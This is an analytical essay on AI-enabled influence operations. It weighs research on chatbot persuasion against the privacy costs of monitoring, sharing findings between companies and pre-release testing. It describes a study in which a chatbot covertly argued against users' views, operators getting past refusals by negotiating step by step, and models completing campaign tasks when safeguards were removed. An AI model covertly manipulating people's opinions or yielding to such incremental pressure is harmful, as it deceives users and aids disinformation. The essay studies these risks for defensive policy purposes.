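The benefits of restricting local voices outweigh the drawbacks only if fluent language makes influence operations noticeably more harmful. To be persuaded by a message, a person has to receive it and then accept it, a distinction that *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies to chatbots. Fluency could help with either step.

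OpenAI's cases suggested that a text's audience depends much more on who publishes it than on how well it reads. Anthropic came to a similar conclusion in September 2026, reporting that most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement and that the widest reach came through state media, including radio and television. Despite its thousands of articles, the French agency's network never spread beyond its own sites and accounts. These results may understate what operators could achieve, because Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience.

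Fluency probably matters more when a text has to get past someone who reads it closely, such as an editor or the staff of a school that receives a forged official letter. A misused "the" is less likely to matter in one of hundreds of replies to a popular post.

On acceptance, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and people could change the views of 6,923 participants, mostly on British policy questions. Participants did not learn whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The models shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

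The models' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters.

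Participants rated the slower, terser model 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale, but it persuaded them less. The restriction also reduced the number of claims the model made, so the result can't isolate how much seeming human affects persuasion. It suggests, though, that a human manner can't make up for having less to say. A fake local's 30-word comment has little room for evidence, but an account that draws people into long private conversations could present more.

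The models' effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion over a longer period. They assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

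A fluent text with a concealed purpose can evidently have very little effect. But in this experiment the concealed persuasion came from the participants' own chatbot, which could address the subject only after they raised it, whereas an operator can raise any subject at any time. Readers might also trust a supposed neighbour more than a chatbot, or be less willing to read what a stranger writes.

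Neither experiment compared native-sounding English with faulty English. The survey about DC Weekly didn't either, because the articles the site copied before it began using GPT-3 were also fluent.

The closest evidence comes from Argyle and colleagues (2025), who compared several kinds of AI persuasion and found that customising a message for its recipient did not make it much more persuasive than a single generic message. This gives reason to doubt that perfectly imitating how Ohioans write would win over many of them. But customising fits a message to the reader, while posing as a local changes who seems to be speaking.

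The best indirect support for the restrictive view comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used 60 British policy questions. Telling people beforehand that a chatbot would try to persuade them, and showing them its instructions, made it less persuasive on every question. A simple label had little effect. People seem to discount an argument when they know its purpose, and a language error might reveal that purpose. A reader who sees "Great Britain is standing on her knees" may wonder who wrote it and why, in which case correcting the error would remove a warning.

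That reasoning is partly untested, because nobody in these experiments had to notice a foreign error and draw a conclusion from it. An experiment could show people the same comment from the same supposed neighbour, with or without typical Russian errors, and measure whether they believe it, trust the account or share the post. If the errors made no difference, there would be little reason to worry about a chatbot removing them.

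Such an experiment would still not measure part of the harm. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Messages from fifty invented neighbours may not change anyone's mind about a data centre but may still convince a councillor that the town opposes it. The persuasion studies measured people's own opinions, not their beliefs about what others think.

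Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power of AI found in studies has not appeared in the real world. This is weak evidence about covert operations, since a successful one might never be discovered. The burden of proof should still lie with those who want to restrict an ordinary use of language, and so far the harm they point to is plausible but has not been measured.

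### Monitoring accounts

A company has to look at more than one request to judge conduct. Anthropic uses software to flag possible violations and a team of investigators to follow up on coordinated abuse. Google's enforcement help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, also describes a combination of automated systems and human review. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That total covers violations of every kind, so it does not show how many influence operators the company caught.

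By monitoring chatbot conversations, developers can detect a campaign before a social media site could, because operators often plan it and write its material before they publish any of it. But monitoring also requires software to examine everyone else's private conversations. People who write in a second language may give up a lot of privacy, since they use chatbots for immigration forms and letters to doctors as well as for advertisements.

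A company can reduce the risk to innocent users by choosing carefully what triggers a human review of an account. Fifty personas in one batch or a template that has produced hundreds of articles under different bylines is a reasonable trigger, but writing to the chatbot in Russian is not. Once investigators have found a deceptive operation on other grounds, the language of the instructions can help them work out who runs it, with much less risk to innocent Russian speakers.

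Users also need a way to challenge mistakes, and OpenAI and Google both allow appeals. Appeals help honest people more than operators, who can open another account, as the person in Bangladesh did many times.

### Sharing findings

Anthropic can't follow an operation once its content is live, while a social media site can see accounts and posts but not the instructions behind them, so each can supply information the other lacks. OpenAI gave other companies technical details of the five operations it exposed in 2024. Anthropic published a hosting identifier that tied the French agency's sites together, along with a sample of their addresses. Outside groups can also inform developers, as when a tip from the research group INPACT led Anthropic to the operator in the Central African Republic.

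The privacy risk depends on what the companies share. The address of a fake news site is already public, so sharing it exposes almost nothing. A user's instructions, phone number and IP address are private, and sharing them by mistake could harm the user. If one company wrongly flagged someone as an operator, several could close that person's accounts. It would be sensible for companies to share public material freely but require much stronger evidence before sharing private data.

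### Testing models before release

Before releasing a model, developers can also test how it responds to would-be operators. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes three such tests from April. One used 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600. Another simulated longer conversations in which someone builds an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time, and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. Opus 4.7's lower score in the longer conversations fits the Malaysian case, where operators got further by negotiating than by asking outright.

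The third test measured whether models could plan and run a campaign on their own. The latest models refused nearly every task when their safeguards were in place, but without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half. Anthropic has since released more capable models.

None of these tests measured how well a model can pass for a member of a community. A developer could test this by asking residents of a town, or speakers of a dialect, to pick out the model's account from real ones. These judges would need to read weeks of posts from each account, because exaggerated dialect is hard to notice in a single comment. The developer would also need real posts for comparison, and would have to consider whether the people who wrote them had agreed to that use.

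It is less clear how a developer should respond to a high score. Making the model worse at local speech would also make it worse for the people who speak that way, and models already tend to turn African American English into textbook English. A high score would be a better reason to watch for users creating personas in bulk than to weaken the model.

Anthropic's practice of pairing harmful requests with legitimate ones could be more useful here than a score for mimicry. A developer could pair the novelist's request about nurses with the request for fifty voters, and check that the model helps with the first and questions the second. It could also submit the plumber's advertisement with instructions in English and then in Polish. If the model raises concerns only about the Polish version, the safeguard is reacting to the user's first language.
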